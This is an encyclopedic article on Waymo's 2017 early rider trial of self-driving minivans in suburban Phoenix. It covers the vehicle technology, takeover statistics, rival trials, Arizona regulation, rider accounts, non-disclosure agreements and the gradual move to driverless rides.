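# Waymo's early rider program: the 2017 public trial of self-driving cars in Phoenix

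## Self-driving cars and public trials before April 2017

Waymo's early rider program was a trial of self-driving cars in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened the program to applications in April 2017. Accepted applicants, called early riders, used its minivans for free for everyday trips. A company employee, called the safety driver, sat at the wheel, watched the self-driving system and took over when necessary. The trial later became a paid service and then, in October 2020, a robotaxi service open to the public with nobody in the driver's seat. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that passengers order as they would a taxi. How much the trial could prove in 2017 depends on what the cars could already do by then and how much of their good record was due to the safety drivers.

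### How the cars drive

Waymo's *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017), the company's first safety report, describes how the minivans worked. Before the cars drove in a new place, Waymo sent test vehicles to build a three-dimensional map of the curbs, lane markers, crosswalks and traffic lights. On the road, the software compared live sensor readings with that map to locate the car more precisely than it could by relying on GPS. Because the map already held the street's fixed features, most of the software's remaining work concerned things that moved or had changed.

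Lidar takes many of the car's measurements by sending out millions of laser pulses a second and timing their echoes. Light travels about 300 meters in a microsecond, so an echo that returns after two microseconds has come from an object 300 meters away, roughly the limit of Waymo's long-range unit. Radar tracks the speed of other road users and keeps working in rain, fog and snow because its longer waves pass around the drops. Cameras detect color, which the system needs to tell a red light from a green one. Microphones pick up sirens.

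The software then works in stages. Perception turns the readings into a list of objects, each with a type, a speed and a heading. Behavior prediction estimates each object's likely paths, which depend on its type, since a pedestrian moves more slowly than a cyclist but can change direction more suddenly. The planner picks the car's lane, speed and trajectory. For example, if a cyclist is riding in an adjacent lane that is closed ahead for construction, the software predicts that the cyclist will move over, and the planner slows the car early to leave room.

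An unprotected left turn, one across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, is difficult for all of these stages at once. Waymo's example was an intersection in Mesa, a suburb of Phoenix, where a flashing yellow arrow lets drivers turn when they find a gap. The car has to avoid endangering oncoming cars without waiting so long that it annoys the drivers behind it. Waymo's engineers rebuilt the intersection in simulation, then varied the speed of the oncoming cars and the timing of the lights, and added pedestrians and motorcycles. After thousands of these runs, the software could inch forward and turn through a gap.

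### Level 4 and the person at the wheel

Engineers grade these systems from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation) on a scale that the standards body SAE International defines in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018). Waymo placed its cars at Level 4, meaning that they drive themselves without human backup, but only within set places and conditions. The lack of human backup separates Level 4 from the levels below. The definition in Standardland's *Level 4 ADS* requires the system to provide its own fallback, without relying on a human to respond to a request to intervene. In Waymo's vans, this fallback consisted of a second computer and backup brakes, steering and power, any of which could help bring the van to a safe stop after a failure. The cars picked up, carried and dropped off riders only within a mapped service area, and passengers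 could not select a destination outside it.

In 2012 Google tested a Level 3 system that drove in a single freeway lane but needed a human to take over at a moment's notice. The people in the driver's seat came to trust it too much and stopped watching the road closely enough to take over safely. Waymo gave this "handoff problem" as one reason for going straight to cars that need no human driver.

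Still, Level 4 describes what a system is designed to do and doesn't specify a failure rate. A company can run a Level 4 car with a safety driver for years while it finds out how often the car would have failed without the driver.

A ride with a safety driver is weaker evidence of what the car can do than a driverless ride, one with nobody in the driver's seat. If a passenger arrives at work after a trip with a safety driver, the trip shows that the car and the human together could manage the route. The human may have braked once at a crosswalk, and nobody can observe what the car would have done otherwise. On a driverless ride no safety driver can step in, so the company has to be confident beforehand that the car can manage without one. A single driverless ride is still little evidence of reliability, because one success is compatible with a serious failure every few hundred miles. It takes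 a great many rides to rule that out.

### From Google's Priuses to Waymo

Google started its self-driving car project in January 2009. The first goal, according to Waymo's timeline, was to drive ten uninterrupted 100-mile routes in Toyota Priuses. By 2015 the team had built the Firefly, a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals.

On October 20, 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone in one of these prototypes through the suburbs of Austin, Texas, from a park to a doctor's office. Waymo (2016) called it the world's first fully self-driven car ride. X, the Google laboratory that housed the project, said the car drove in ordinary morning traffic without a test driver. The car had no controls, so Mahan could not have corrected it. This makes the ride the best evidence of driverless ability from these years, though it was only one trip on one route. Google published the details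 only in December 2016, and a commentator in Robohub's *Google car is now Waymo* suspected that it was responding to the press coverage two rivals had received for their public trials that autumn.

A safety driver cannot take over in a car without a steering wheel, and the project chose a more conventional vehicle for its larger fleet. In May 2016, Google and Fiat Chrysler announced a deal for 100 Chrysler Pacifica hybrid minivans, which kept the ordinary controls that let a person drive by hand. In July, Fortune (2016) put Google's existing fleet at 55 self-driving cars, so the order would nearly triple it.

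In December 2016 the project became Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo announced that its next step would be to let people use the cars to run errands, commute or get home after a night out. The 100 minivans began to appear on public roads early in 2017 (Waymo, 2017).

### Miles and takeovers

Waymo's cars had driven more than 2.5 million miles on public roads by February 2017, according to the company's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017), and 3.5 million by that October, according to the safety report published that month. If the pace between those dates was steady, they had driven about 2.8 million miles by late April.

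Waymo also liked to cite its rate of takeovers, which are moments when the safety driver takes control from the self-driving system. Takeovers are called disengagements in official reports, and California required companies that tested there to report them every year. For the twelve months to November 2016, Waymo (2016) reported 124 takeovers in 635,868 miles, or one per 5,128 miles. The previous report had shown 341 in 424,331 miles, or one per 1,244.

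About 95 percent of this fourfold improvement came from a drop in takeovers that began when the system detected a fault in itself, such as a broken wire or an odd sensor reading. The rate of these takeovers fell from 0.64 to 0.07 per thousand miles. The rate of takeovers that safety drivers began for safety's sake fell only from 0.16 to 0.13, so the driving itself improved much less than the total suggests. The causes Waymo listed for the 124 events included 51 software discrepancies, 30 unwanted maneuvers, 20 perception errors and one case of weather.

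The count also leaves out most of the times a human took the wheel. Drivers took over many thousands of times a year, and Waymo classed the vast majority of these cases as routine. California's rule covered only technology failures and cases where safe operation required a human. To judge whether a driver's intervention had mattered for safety, Waymo's engineers replayed it in a simulator and predicted what the car would have done. The published rate therefore depends partly on Waymo's own model of its car. There is no reason to think Waymo abused this, since it told its drivers to take over whenever in doubt and said it was not trying to minimize the count, but outsiders could not check the predictions.

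The rate gives a rough idea of how much work remained for the safety driver. At one takeover per 5,000 miles, a fleet of 100 minivans each driving 50 miles a day would produce one takeover a day. When the system detected a fault and handed over control, the safety driver responded in 0.9 seconds on average. A driverless van would have had to deal with each of those faults by itself. The rate does not measure crashes, however. None of the takeovers that companies reported for 2016 ended in an accident, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, and many of the 124 might have ended harmlessly with no human aboard.

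The figure is more impressive when compared with those of Waymo's rivals. Nine companies reported a total of 2,578 takeovers for 2016, and Waymo accounted for only 124 of them despite driving over 95 percent of the miles. Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* (2017) judged Waymo's distance between takeovers to be one or two orders of magnitude better than the others'. Companies had some latitude in what they counted, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Waymo's rate barely improved in 2017, to one takeover per 5,595 miles, but reached one per 11,017 miles in 2018 (Waymo, 2019).

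### Singapore and Pittsburgh

Waymo led on these numbers, but two other companies carried members of the public first. On August 25, 2016, nuTonomy, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began offering free rides in Singapore. Autocar Professional published the company's announcement, which called it the world's first public trial of a robotaxi service, and Guinness World Records' *First self-driving taxi service* also lists it as the first.

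nuTonomy's trial in Singapore was small. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Self-driving taxis hit the streets of Singapore* described six modified electric cars that ran only in a 2.5-square-mile business and residential district and stopped only at specified points. Each car had a safety driver in front and a researcher in the back who watched the computers. Riders needed an invitation. Dozens had signed up by the launch, and thousands did so within 48 hours, according to DW's *Robo-taxis open to public in Singapore*, though nuTonomy's chief executive would not disclose how many rides the cars had given. In September the company opened the trial to the general public through the ride-hailing app Grab.

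Uber followed in Pittsburgh on September 14, 2016, with free rides in self-driving Ford Fusions. eWeek's *Uber Starts Testing Four Self-Driving Cars on Pittsburgh Streets* reported that the company chose the riders from a list of loyal customers. Neither Reuters nor the Associated Press reported how many there were. The Associated Press's *Uber riders in Pittsburgh get a taste of driverless future* (2016) called Uber the first company to offer such rides to the general public in the United States. It also quoted a bartender who found the 15-minute trip to work much like any other Uber ride.

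According to Reuters reporting used in *Uber Debuts Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh* (Toh, 2016), only four cars were available to passengers at the start, each with two employees in the front seats. On a press ride of about an hour, the car crossed a bridge, passed a mail truck and slowed for an opening car door without help, but the staff intervened every few miles. Under company protocol, the safety driver took control to let pedestrians cross, get through a construction zone and turn left across traffic. A passenger could have a smooth ride, as the bartender did, even though a person handled some of the hardest driving.

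The Phoenix program was not the first public trial of self-driving cars in the world or in the United States. Waymo claimed only that it was the first public trial of its own cars, which is accurate. KTAR's *Waymo chooses metro Phoenix for new self-driving rider program* (2017) reproduced the company's message of April 25, 2017, which announced "the first public trial of our self-driving cars".

### Why Phoenix

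Google began testing around Phoenix in the spring of 2016, a year before the program opened, and presented the area as a challenge. Its head of business operations, Jennifer Haroon, said desert conditions would show how the sensors coped with extreme temperatures and dust, as Claims Journal (2016) reported. A spokesperson later also cited unfamiliar vegetation and golf-cart crossings.

Most outside observers have stressed how easy the Phoenix suburbs are for self-driving cars. Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster* put the suburbs, with their wide streets, few pedestrians or cyclists and near-constant sun, at the opposite end of the spectrum from the dense center of San Francisco. In *Expanding our footprint in Arizona* (2019), Waymo also praised the broad streets and sunny days, along with a suburban population that depends on cars. That dependence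 mattered for a trial of everyday trips, because people who already drive everywhere make many trips that the trial could use.

The two accounts are compatible, since dust and heat test the hardware while crowded streets test the software. Wide roads also pose difficulties. Tech Brew's *Why some robotaxi companies are looking for their goldilocks cities* (2022) pointed to Phoenix boulevards with 45 mph limits and often three lanes in each direction. An unprotected left turn across three lanes of traffic at that speed leaves little room for error in judging a gap. Even so, good results in these suburbs would be weak evidence of how the same cars would perform in an old, crowded city center.

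Arizona also had favorable rules for self-driving cars. On August 25, 2015, Governor Doug Ducey signed Executive Order 2015-09, which directed state agencies to support the testing and operation of self-driving cars on public roads. The order set few conditions for pilot programs. According to the law firm Snell & Wilmer, the developer had to authorize the operator, the operator needed a US driver's license and had to be able to direct the car if it needed assistance, and the owner had to show proof of financial responsibility. When Uber moved test cars to the state in December 2016, the Arizona Department of Transportation advertised in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) that Arizona required "no special permits or licensing" and registered self-driving cars like any other vehicle.

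California, where Google had done most of its driving, required a testing permit as well as the yearly takeover reports. In December 2015 it also proposed to require a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a licensed driver in every test car, which would have kept the Firefly off the road unless it was modified. Google fought the proposal in public, as Fortune (2016) reported in April. The Pacificas, with their ordinary controls and safety drivers, could have met those terms. Carrying members of the public required separate permission, which Waymo did not get from California until July 2019.

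Arizona's lighter rules made the program harder to judge from outside. Waymo's published takeover rates came from its California reports and covered only California roads, so they exclude the miles that the early riders traveled.

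## The program in operation, April 2017 to 2018

Waymo opened the early rider program to applications on April 25, 2017, with a blog post about a couple named Ted and Candace and their four children. The family had been riding in Waymo's cars to work, school, soccer practice and choir rehearsal for a month. Waymo promised to accept "hundreds of people with diverse backgrounds and transportation needs". They would have access to the fleet every day, at any hour, anywhere in an area "about twice the size of San Francisco", rather than getting just one or two rides. The rides would be free, though John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, said the company would eventually charge for them.

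A handful of other residents had started around the same time as Ted and Candace. Waymo's post placed this in the last month, but Korosec (2017), in *Waymo Is Inviting Hundreds of People to Use Its Self-Driving Minivans*, wrote that the first families had been riding for two months, so the rides probably began in February or March. A spokesperson told Hawkins, in *Waymo's self-driving minivans are now offering rides to real people in Arizona*, that these first riders were contacts of Waymo employees, which helps explain why Waymo wanted applications from strangers. Krafcik wanted to see how "real people, outside the Google environment" would use the cars, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Google's Autonomous Cars to Get Their First Real Riders* (2017), and hoped they would use them for all their transportation.

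### Who could join

Applicants had to be over 18 and live inside the test region, according to BBC News' *Google driverless cars free to public in Phoenix*. The region included the suburbs of Chandler, Gilbert, Mesa and Tempe. Children could ride as members of a household, and by 2019 Waymo used its online form to tell minors to have a parent apply for the whole family.

The form asked where applicants lived, which three places they visited most often, and whether their household included children, senior citizens or people without a driver's license, according to Phoenix New Times' *Here's How You Can Apply To Get Free Rides*. Some applicants then got more questions by email. Waymo chose riders based on the types of trips they wanted to take and their willingness to make the service their main way of getting around.

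These criteria make sense for a study of daily use, because a person who takes the van to the dentist, the supermarket and a bar will run into more problems than someone who tries it once. But they also favor enthusiasts. According to the report Waymo published after the first year, all the applicants said they wanted to try self-driving technology. The program could therefore show how enthusiasts behaved when rides were free, but not how many Phoenix residents would want such a service or how the reluctant ones would take to it.

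### Riders, vans and the service area

By June 2018 Waymo had over 400 riders and, according to 9to5Google, had received 20,000 applications. Since several riders could belong to one household, Waymo must have accepted fewer than 2 percent of the applications. The number of riders had reached the promised "hundreds", but it then grew slowly if at all. In August Waymo still put it at "well over 400".

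Waymo's count of over 400 riders more likely covers everyone who had access than people who rode daily. Its one-year report said that these riders "use Waymo every day, at any time", and 9to5Google reported nearly 400 daily riders. But Waymo's report also mentions a rider who bikes to work every day and needs Waymo only for weekend errands.

The first accepted applicants shared fewer than 100 minivans, along with some of Waymo's older Lexus SUVs, which The Drive's *Waymo Now Giving Self-Driving Car Rides to the Public in Phoenix* listed as part of the program. Waymo had 100 minivans, divided between Phoenix and Mountain View, California, and announced in April 2017 that it would add 500 more. MacRumors (2017) mistakenly gave the Phoenix program a fleet of 600 minivans, and BBC News gave it 500. Korosec reported that Waymo would spread the new vans over its test areas, which also included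 Mountain View, Austin in Texas and Kirkland in Washington. Fiat Chrysler had not built them yet. It planned to step up production in May, after which Waymo still had to install its sensors and computers.

The Phoenix fleet grew. Bloomberg's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Near* describes a July 2018 visit to a suburban depot where a few dispatchers managed hundreds of vehicles and workers were fitting sensors to some 50 more. Four hundred riders, many of whom traveled together, would hardly have needed so many cars, so much of the fleet was probably collecting test miles without passengers.

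Waymo did not publish the number of trips the early riders took, the miles they covered or the number of takeovers during their rides, and Arizona did not require it to report them. The one-year report said that Waymo's cars were driving more than 24,000 miles a day nationwide. Even if each of the 400 riders had taken two five-mile trips a day, always alone, their rides would have accounted for only 4,000 of those miles, about a sixth. Nobody outside Waymo could calculate the most useful figure, the number of takeovers per hundred passenger trips in Phoenix.

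The service area seems to have barely grown in the program's first fifteen months. At twice the size of San Francisco, which has about 47 square miles of land, it would have started at about 94 square miles. Bloomberg gave the operating area as 100 square miles in July 2018. TOMNET's *Valley Metro*, an information page for a later study of Waymo's service, gave the edges as Broadway Road in the north, Chandler Heights Road in the south, 48th Street in the west and Mesa Drive or McQueen Road in the east. Downtown Phoenix is outside those boundaries.

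An area of this size could cover most of a rider's errands but not their commute. Reid Beer, a Chandler resident, told Business Insider (*Waymo One passengers reveal what it's really like to ride*) that he used Waymo for nearly everything but had to drive himself to work because his workplace was a mile outside the boundary.

### A trip from start to finish

When the program opened, Waymo would not show reporters the app or explain how it worked. Riders and staff later described what happened on a trip, mostly in 2018 and early 2019.

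Riders opened the app and chose a destination and a pickup point on a map. The pickup choice was difficult to design because Waymo programmed its cars to obey traffic laws, so they could pull over only in certain places. Ryan Powell, who led Waymo's design work, said in Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars* that people mistook some early markings for these places for traffic information. Waymo settled on blue shading along the curb because early riders understood it best.

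The van then drove to the pickup point. Kyla Jackson, a 17-year-old early rider whom Bloomberg followed to school, waited about five minutes for hers. She slid open the door, fastened her seat belt and pressed a blue button above her head to start the ride. Screens on the backs of the front seats showed the destination, so passengers could tell they were in the right van.

During the ride, the screens also displayed a simplified version of what the sensors detected. Other vehicles appeared as flat blue rectangles and the van's path as a green line. Pedestrians and cyclists appeared in more detail, as clusters of laser points, because riders liked to see arms and legs move. Waymo had first tried drawing cars with laser points as well, but lidar detects only the side of a car that faces it, so the cars looked half-finished, and the designers worried that riders would doubt the system. Messages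 at the bottom of the screen explained pauses, for instance that the van was waiting for people to cross. The display was meant to reassure passengers and probably did, but it was a poor guide to how well the software was performing, because designers could remove a drawing that looked like an error without changing how the van drove.

A ceiling console had one button to request that the van pull over and another to call a support agent. Riders could also reach support through the app. The safety driver had no authority to depart from the set route, so a rider who wanted a new destination had to ask support staff in a central office.

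About a minute before arrival, a recorded voice reminded passengers to take their belongings. After the trip, the app asked them to rate it out of five and leave comments.

### The person in the front seat

Waymo wanted the rides to work as if the front seat were empty, and it set rules for riders and safety drivers. Jean, a movie host in Tempe, told Waymo's blog (Waymo, 2019) that her first ride was awkward because staff had told her not to speak to the driver and she is "compulsively chatty". Beer said riders could say hello and good night but not hold a conversation.

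The fullest description comes from an anonymous rider Futurism called Carl, who had signed the non-disclosure agreement. He used the service periodically for about five months, up to January 2019. During onboarding, Waymo told him not to talk to the safety drivers, ask them technical questions or record video. One driver chatted with him anyway, seemed surprised to hear about the rule, and guessed the reason: "we're supposed to give the driverless experience".

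Whenever the van had trouble, such as when it took too long to make a left turn, the driver dictated a note that Waymo could match with the sensor data from that moment. Carl at first mistook these notes for small talk. Once, when he walked toward the van and it braked hard, the driver commented on the braking and Carl apologized. The driver replied, "Oh, I'm not talking to you." On several of his rides, a second employee sat in the passenger seat with a laptop. Waymo was using the program to test different staffing arrangements in the car, among other experimental features.

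Pretending the car had no driver helped Waymo learn what riders would ask in a driverless car. Riders' questions, whether about the route or a lost pair of sunglasses, all went to the support line, which gave Waymo a record of them while a driver was still in the car. The simulation was much less useful for learning whether people would feel safe alone, because passengers could see someone at the wheel and knew that person could help, even if the driver stayed quiet.

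### How the families used the cars

Riders' most common destination was work, followed by restaurants, schools and bars, according to 9to5Google. They also went shopping and sometimes to car repair shops. Household members were aged 9 to 69, according to Waymo's one-year figures. Some were too young to drive, and others had no license for medical reasons. One rider, Neha, had avoided driving since she witnessed a fatal crash, and took Waymo to work and the grocery store. Lilla, in Mesa, rode to a friend's house to carpool to the gym, and lent her car to friends because she needed it less.

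Bloomberg's story about the Jacksons gives the most detail on a single household. Samantha and T'Shaka Jackson, their daughter Kyla and their 12-year-old son TJ lived in Chandler according to Bloomberg, or in Tempe according to Waymo (2018). They had been riding for about a year and had largely stopped using their own cars inside the service area. The vans took them to track practice, the grocery store, the movies and the train station. Kyla rode to school, to parties and to her job at a burger chain, and was in no hurry to get a driver's license. TJ could not ride alone because unaccompanied riders had to be at least 16.

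By July 2018 the Jacksons' app had begun to show prices, although the rides were still free. It listed Kyla's trip to school at $5 and an 11.3-mile trip at $19.15, or about $1.70 a mile. That was close to what Uber and Lyft charged in Phoenix and below the local taxi rate of roughly $2.50 a mile. Waymo told Bloomberg that the prices were placeholders meant to get feedback and did not reflect the pricing models it was considering.

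Even placeholder prices changed how the family thought about the service. At those prices, Kyla would spend $1,800 a year if she rode to school and back on 180 days. Her parents already owned cars, so they would compare the price of a Waymo trip with the cost of gasoline, and Bloomberg judged that this would make the service hard to sell for everyday errands. Kyla hoped her parents would subsidize her rides, and the family thought the rides would still be safer than having her drive and cheaper than buying and insuring another car. These reactions are only a slightly better guide to demand than the free rides were, because Waymo had not yet charged anyone, and people often say they would pay a price but balk when the charge is real.

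### What Waymo learned

Most of the lessons in Waymo's one-year report concern the passenger's experience. The first was that riders cared a great deal about exactly where the van stopped, since they didn't want to carry groceries down the block in an Arizona summer. Waymo was working to get its vans as close as possible to the most convenient door. On Samantha Jackson's first trip to the mall, the van took what she called "the most asinine route" and then drove all around the parking lot. Waymo later marked drop-off points on the map for popular destinations.

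Riders also had more questions than the company had prepared for. They wanted to know how to play their own music, which route the van would take, how to recover lost sunglasses and whether they could bring a service animal. Waymo (2018) said it made the support buttons in its cars so prominent because of these questions from first-time riders. Some riders fell asleep, and Waymo had to work out how the car should gently wake them at the destination. Lilla, who had sometimes left the van's door open, noticed that it had started reminding her to shut it.

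These findings are useful, and some would have been hard to get from employees, who know the product too well. But the report was a promotional post with few numbers. It left out how often vans stopped in the wrong place, how long riders waited and how many people dropped out. It also didn't address whether the cars were ready to drive without a safety driver, though Waymo had not claimed in its April 2017 announcement that the program would settle this. The questions listed there were where people wanted to go, how they communicated with the cars, and what information and controls they wanted inside.

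### The non-disclosure agreement

Early riders signed what Business Insider called "strict non-disclosure agreements", which barred them from speaking publicly about their rides. Companies often, and reasonably, ask for this when outsiders test an unfinished product. Testers see features that may be gone in a month, and a video of a van stuck behind a bus would spread much further than videos of uneventful trips to the supermarket, while giving a less accurate idea of the typical ride. Waymo also had a particular reason to worry about leaks in April 2017, because it was suing Uber over the alleged theft of its lidar designs.

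That last reason doesn't justify much of the agreement, since a passenger cannot learn how to build a lidar unit by riding in a van. The comparison with other product tests is also imperfect. Bugs in a secretly tested phone app mostly affect people who agreed to take part, but Waymo's vans shared the road with drivers, cyclists and schoolchildren who had not agreed to the trial, and Arizona did not collect data on their behalf. The riders' accounts would therefore have been one of the few independent sources of information.

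For well over a year, the public mostly heard from riders Waymo had selected. Waymo featured Ted and Candace in a post and video, and Neha and Lilla on its blog. Bloomberg disclosed that Waymo had made the Jacksons available for its story. This doesn't mean the families were insincere or scripted, and some described problems with the cars. Samantha Jackson told Bloomberg about a van that stopped behind a construction container and needed the safety driver to take over, and Kyla said the crowd in her school's parking lot could paralyze the car.

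The selected accounts are good evidence that some households relied on the vans for everyday travel, but they cannot show how common problems were. If one rider in ten had been thoroughly unhappy with the service, that would have been about 40 people, and a company picking half a dozen families for publicity could easily have avoided them all without lying. The accounts are therefore weak evidence about the average rider, and even weaker evidence about how often the vans failed.

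Waymo evidently still saw value in secrecy in 2021, when it again required a non-disclosure agreement for its San Francisco trial, as The Robot Report noted. But the agreements also kept satisfied riders quiet. In January 2020 Krafcik complained in an interview that people were not sharing their rides on social media. JJ Ricks, a student who had joined the program in 2019 and badly wanted to post videos, told The Next Web for *What's it like being a passenger in a self-driving taxi?* (2021) that he pointed out to Waymo on Twitter that riders weren't allowed to share, and that the company released him from his agreement two months later.

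## From safety drivers to driverless rides, November 2017 to October 2020

Waymo began moving its employees out of the driver's seat about six months after it opened the early rider program. On November 7, 2017, Waymo (2017) announced that "a subset of our fleet" was driving in part of the Phoenix area with nobody at the wheel, and that early riders would be among the first passengers. Waymo took almost three more years to offer driverless rides to the general public.

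### The empty driver's seat

At first, a Waymo employee still rode in the back of these vans, according to *Look, Ma, No Driver! Waymo Robot Cars In Arizona Go Fully Autonomous* (2017). The employee could talk to a passenger or call for help but could not steer away from a child in the road, so the software had to handle emergencies by itself. John Simpson of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog told the reporter that Waymo was wrong to test an unfinished product this way. He argued that a bug in a car can kill someone, while a bug in Gmail might only lose an email or two.

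Within months, early riders could hail driverless minivans, though the driverless part of the program was still small, according to Korosec (2018) in *Waymo Early Riders Can Hail Actual Driverless Minivans Now*. On March 13, 2018, Waymo released a video of passengers who giggled at the empty driver's seat, then yawned and looked at their phones. One fell asleep. Hawkins, in *Waymo's fully driverless minivans are already putting people to sleep*, reported that a Waymo employee and a camera operator were also in the vans, and that Waymo planned to keep an employee aboard during the initial phase.

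### The crash in Tempe

Five days after the video came out, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber had been running its own robotaxi service with safety drivers there since February 2017.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 45 mph, the car was then about 370 feet away. The system never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path, and Uber had designed it to leave emergency braking to the safety driver. The driver was looking down at a phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver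 would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

Uber halted its testing in every city, and Governor Ducey suspended its permission to test in Arizona. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2018), Ducey called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. The suspension did not apply to Waymo, whose early riders kept riding. Ducey had loosened the state's rules on March 1, less than three weeks before the crash. Under the new order, a company that wanted to run cars with nobody inside had to confirm to the state in writing that the cars met all the requirements, according to the federal Alternative Fuels Data Center. If the self-driving system failed, the car had to come to a safe stop.

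The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. It recommended that the state require companies to apply for permission to test, and to include in the application a plan for handling inattentive safety drivers.

The crash involved a different system, so it provides little evidence about Waymo's software. It does show that safety drivers protect people only while they are paying attention, a problem Google had run into in 2012. This gave Waymo reason to be wary of long supervised testing as well as driverless rides.

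### Waymo One opens with drivers

On December 5, 2018, Waymo launched its paid service, Waymo One, for "hundreds of early riders" (Waymo, 2018). Phoenix New Times' *Drivers Needed* (2018) put the number of people eligible at about 400. They saw a price estimate before accepting a trip and could bring guests, with a limit of three adults and a child per ride. Waymo also released them from their non-disclosure agreements. The early rider program continued alongside Waymo One as a test group for unfinished features, which its members still had to keep confidential.

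In Robohub's *Waymo soft launches in Phoenix, but…* (2018), a former member of Google's self-driving team was a little disappointed and found it unclear that the service differed much from what the early riders already had. For anyone trying to judge the cars, the biggest change was that riders could now talk about the service.

Every Waymo One van had a safety driver, although the company had been aiming for a driverless service by the end of the year. Waymo said the drivers were there "for riders' comfort and convenience", but safety must also have been a reason. In November, The Information's *Waymo's Cars Play It Safer After Incidents and 'Driver Fatigue'* had reported that Waymo, out of concern for safety, had recently put safety drivers back behind the wheel of its most advanced vans. For about a year before that, they had generally sat in the passenger seat or the back. When a Phoenix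 New Times reporter visited the Chandler depot, eight vans pulled up in about half an hour, all with someone at the wheel.

This return of the safety drivers explains much of the apparent conflict between the March video and later reports that nearly all rides had drivers. The video showed real rides with an empty driver's seat, but only a small group of early riders could take them, an employee rode along, and by late autumn Waymo had largely put safety drivers back behind the wheel.

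Two papers by Waymo employees give a rough idea of how rare driverless driving was before 2019. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, counted 74,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, counted 65,000 in the Phoenix area since January 2019. Waymo's cars therefore drove at most 9,000 driverless miles before 2019, including the Firefly's trips in Austin. They drove at least 6.5 million miles in total between October 2017 and December 2018, so fewer than one mile in 700 was driverless.

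The figure of 9,000 miles is hard to reconcile with Korosec (2017). *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service* reported that about 100 vans were driving around Chandler without a driver, which would average only 90 miles per van. Either far fewer vans took part, or Waymo later left out many of the miles driven with employees in the other seats. If Waymo left those miles out, it did not itself regard those trips as driverless.

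### How the vans drove

Michael Richardson, a technologist who joined the early rider program in September 2018, gave the first independent account of the rides to Ars Technica that December. He mistakenly thought Waymo had released him from his non-disclosure agreement. Waymo let the interview run anyway and promised not to take legal action, according to Futurism's *A Waymo Rider Talked Publicly About the Service*.

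Richardson had taken only two round trips, on September 28 and October 6. He was impressed by how well the van got around but said it took longer routes to avoid a freeway and a tricky left turn. He also remembered safety drivers taking over several times. Waymo's records showed one takeover, and Richardson conceded that he might have misremembered. Waymo's count may well be right, but the only records came from Waymo itself.

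The other accounts came from "Carl", Futurism's anonymous rider, and from Reid Beer and Shawn Metz, who had taken more than 100 rides between them when they spoke to Business Insider. All four riders were broadly positive. Beer said he could count on his hands the number of minutes a safety driver had spent driving. Carl trusted the car, but on one late-night trip in November the safety driver drove the whole way.

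Riders complained mostly about a few maneuvers, most often unprotected left turns. Beer's van once waited for one to two minutes with two cars behind it before the safety driver made the turn. Carl's driver took over at a green light without a left arrow because the van was too hesitant. If a van needs six seconds to clear three oncoming lanes, a car approaching at 45 mph covers about 400 feet in that time. The software therefore has to judge the speed of a car at least that far away and predict whether its driver will speed up or slow down. Human drivers often accept a tighter gap because they expect the other driver to slow down, and a van that doesn't count on this has to wait longer.

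Responding to Richardson's account, Waymo said its vans "regularly" completed unprotected left turns. It added that such turns on high-speed roads were among the most difficult maneuvers and that it would be cautious.

Merging also depends on other drivers' cooperation. On Carl's first freeway trip, nobody let the van in from the on-ramp. It sped up to the speed limit, found no opening, left the freeway and merged successfully at the next ramp. On another trip it couldn't get into the right lane for his stop, drove a quarter of a mile past it and made a U-turn to come back. A human driver would probably have signaled and edged over until someone made room. Carl said the van didn't signal at all in these cases and seemed to use its turn signal only once it had found a gap. Waymo said its vans regularly slow down and signal before changing lanes. Both accounts could be true, since a van might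 do this in light traffic and still fail to on a crowded ramp. Waymo acknowledged to Phoenix New Times that its vans could take too long to merge when other drivers were assertive.

Stopped buses were also difficult, because to get around one that partly blocks the lane, a van has to cross a lane line it normally treats as a boundary, check for traffic in the next lane and predict whether the bus is about to leave. It also has to recognize a school bus with flashing lights, which it must not pass. Richardson's safety driver took over and steered around a city bus. Carl's van stopped before an intersection because a bus was at a stop on the far side, and the drivers behind honked. Waymo said its vans could steer around an obstruction when this was legal and safe, but should wait when, for example, there were flashing lights.

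In all three situations, the van could avoid a crash by waiting, though this delayed its passengers and the traffic behind it. The riders' stories are mostly about excessive caution, which is much better than recklessness. But it was still an obstacle to removing the driver, because a driverless van that waits too long to turn left may block the road until someone helps it remotely.

Four riders' accounts can't show how often any of this happened. The riders made up about 1 percent of the people with access, had all volunteered for the trial, and were more likely to remember problems than uneventful trips. Richardson's sample was the smallest, with one takeover in four one-way trips, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about one trip in 100 to four in five. The accounts are better evidence of which maneuvers were hard, because the riders independently described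 the same problems and Waymo admitted to some of them.

The riders also disagreed about whether the vans were ready to drive alone. Beer said he would be comfortable without a safety driver, while Metz was glad to have one.

### Driverless rides for a few hundred people

Waymo One grew slowly. Waymo had passed 1,000 riders by May 2019, according to Fortune (2019). On the service's first anniversary that December, Waymo told reporters it had about 1,500 monthly users across Waymo One and the early rider program. VentureBeat also reported that Waymo had given over 100,000 rides since 2017 and that weekly rides had tripled since January. New riders usually still had to go through the early rider program before joining Waymo One.

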